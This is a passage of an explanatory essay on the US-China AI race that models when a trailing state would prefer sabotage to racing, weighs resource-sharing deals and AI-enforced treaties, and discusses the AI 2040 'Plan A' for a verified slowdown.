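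Governments could also have reason to fear the period before abundance. A government that expects a rival to develop much stronger AI may prefer to act while it still can. This is the commitment problem again, since the rival cannot easily make a believable promise to show restraint after it has won.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has an example that can show when this fear would set in. In it, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. One of them will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that it can take almost everything, leaving the winner with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Both governments value resources by their logarithm, as in Drexler's model.

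If a government has a probability *p* of winning, the race is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 10,000<sup>*p*</sup> units. The table shows this value for a leader and a laggard.

| Leader's chance of winning | What the race is worth to the leader | What the race is worth to the laggard |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 |

If each side had an even chance of winning, both would rather race than keep the 10 units they have. Once the trailing side's chance fell below 25 percent, it would rather keep what it has, even though the race would make the winner 1000 times richer. It would then have a reason to sabotage its rival's data centres if doing so could stop the race for good. Once its chance fell below about 17 percent, sabotage would be worthwhile even if the attack and the retaliation cost it half of what it had.

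These figures leave out a lot. The laggard might be wrong about its chances, and its rival might rebuild the data centres within a year. An attack might also start a nuclear war, which would destroy far more than half of what the laggard had. A country that "lost" a race to a friendly rival might still become much richer, as most countries did after Britain industrialised first. If the laggard expected to end up with 20 units, it would never prefer the present world to the race.

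### Sharing the gains before anyone wins

Forethought proposes that the United States and China agree to share future resources while neither knows who will win the AI race. In its example, an even split would guarantee each side 5,000 units, while each values racing at even odds at only 100, so both would be far better off with the deal.

The case for acting early is that the leader would insist on a larger share of the resources as its lead grows. A leader with a 75 percent chance of winning would accept as little as a tenth, but one with a 99 percent chance would want about 91 percent. Both sides would accept an even split only while each had at least about an 8 percent chance of winning.

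The gains from this deal depend entirely on the assumption that governments dislike risk. If each government valued every unit equally, the race at even odds would be worth 5,000.5 units to each, slightly more than an even split. The cost of fighting would still be a reason to make a deal, but a leader who cared only about coming first, or who believed he was destined to win, might refuse it.

Enforcement is the most serious difficulty. A side that was sure it could take everything would gain by breaking the agreement, and sanctions or a damaged reputation would do little to deter it. Forethought suggests that both sides could grow at the same pace, so neither got far enough ahead to cheat successfully. Each would need to see what the other was building and be able to punish small violations. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences worked on a similar principle, because it left both superpowers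 open to retaliation.

Each side could also hand some decisions to AI systems that would punish its own government for breaking the deal, or the two could jointly build an AI-controlled force to police the deal. Forethought admits that officials might find such systems too strange and untested to trust. Each side might be unable to check that the other's system would really punish the government that built it. A joint force strong enough to restrain two superpowers would be dangerous if anyone seized control of it.

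A shorter agreement might be easier to accept. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know how valuable the continent would be. But as an agreement on AI neared its end, each side would have a reason to race for a stronger position in the next negotiation. Governments that signed a permanent deal, though, might later find that they had badly misjudged what they were giving away.

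Even a perfectly enforced deal between the United States and China would leave out about four-fifths of humanity. Forethought notes that other states could make such deals too, but a weak country has little chance of winning the AI race, so it has little to bargain with. Its people would depend on the generosity of the two powers. An even split between the two governments also wouldn't guarantee that either shared its half with its own citizens.

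### Slowing down together

*AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a different agreement. Under the group's Plan A, the American and Chinese governments agree to verified limits on AI and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. The group is recommending this plan, not predicting it, and calls it the least bad one it knows of.

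A delay could reduce several of the dangers described above. If neither side was about to win, neither would have an urgent reason to attack. Workers would have more time to adjust, and governments could decide who should own the machines before a few companies owned nearly all of them. The scenario includes a "Citizen's Dividend", which lets ordinary people share in the growth.

One reader of the announcement objected to the politics of Plan A, which requires American leaders to accept by about 2028 that superintelligence is close and that they cannot deal with it separately from their rivalry with China. The reader thought most politicians saw the two issues as unrelated. A president who came to believe in superintelligence might also take over the AI companies, which would be popular and easy to explain to voters. The reader doubted that a deal with China could coexist with private ownership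 of something so dangerous.

The doubt about private ownership seems overstated, since governments already inspect private chemical plants under an international treaty. The doubt about politicians is harder to dismiss, but a frightening accident could change their minds quickly. Drexler wanted people to have draft agreements ready in case that happened.

If wealth does prevent civil wars in poor countries, a ten-year delay could also lead to wars that earlier growth would have prevented. The scenario avoids some of this harm because its world economy still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70 percent a year, even with strict limits on AI and robots. But at that pace, a country that fell two years behind its rival would have an economy only about a third as large, so inspectors would have to catch cheating within months, before it could change which side was stronger.
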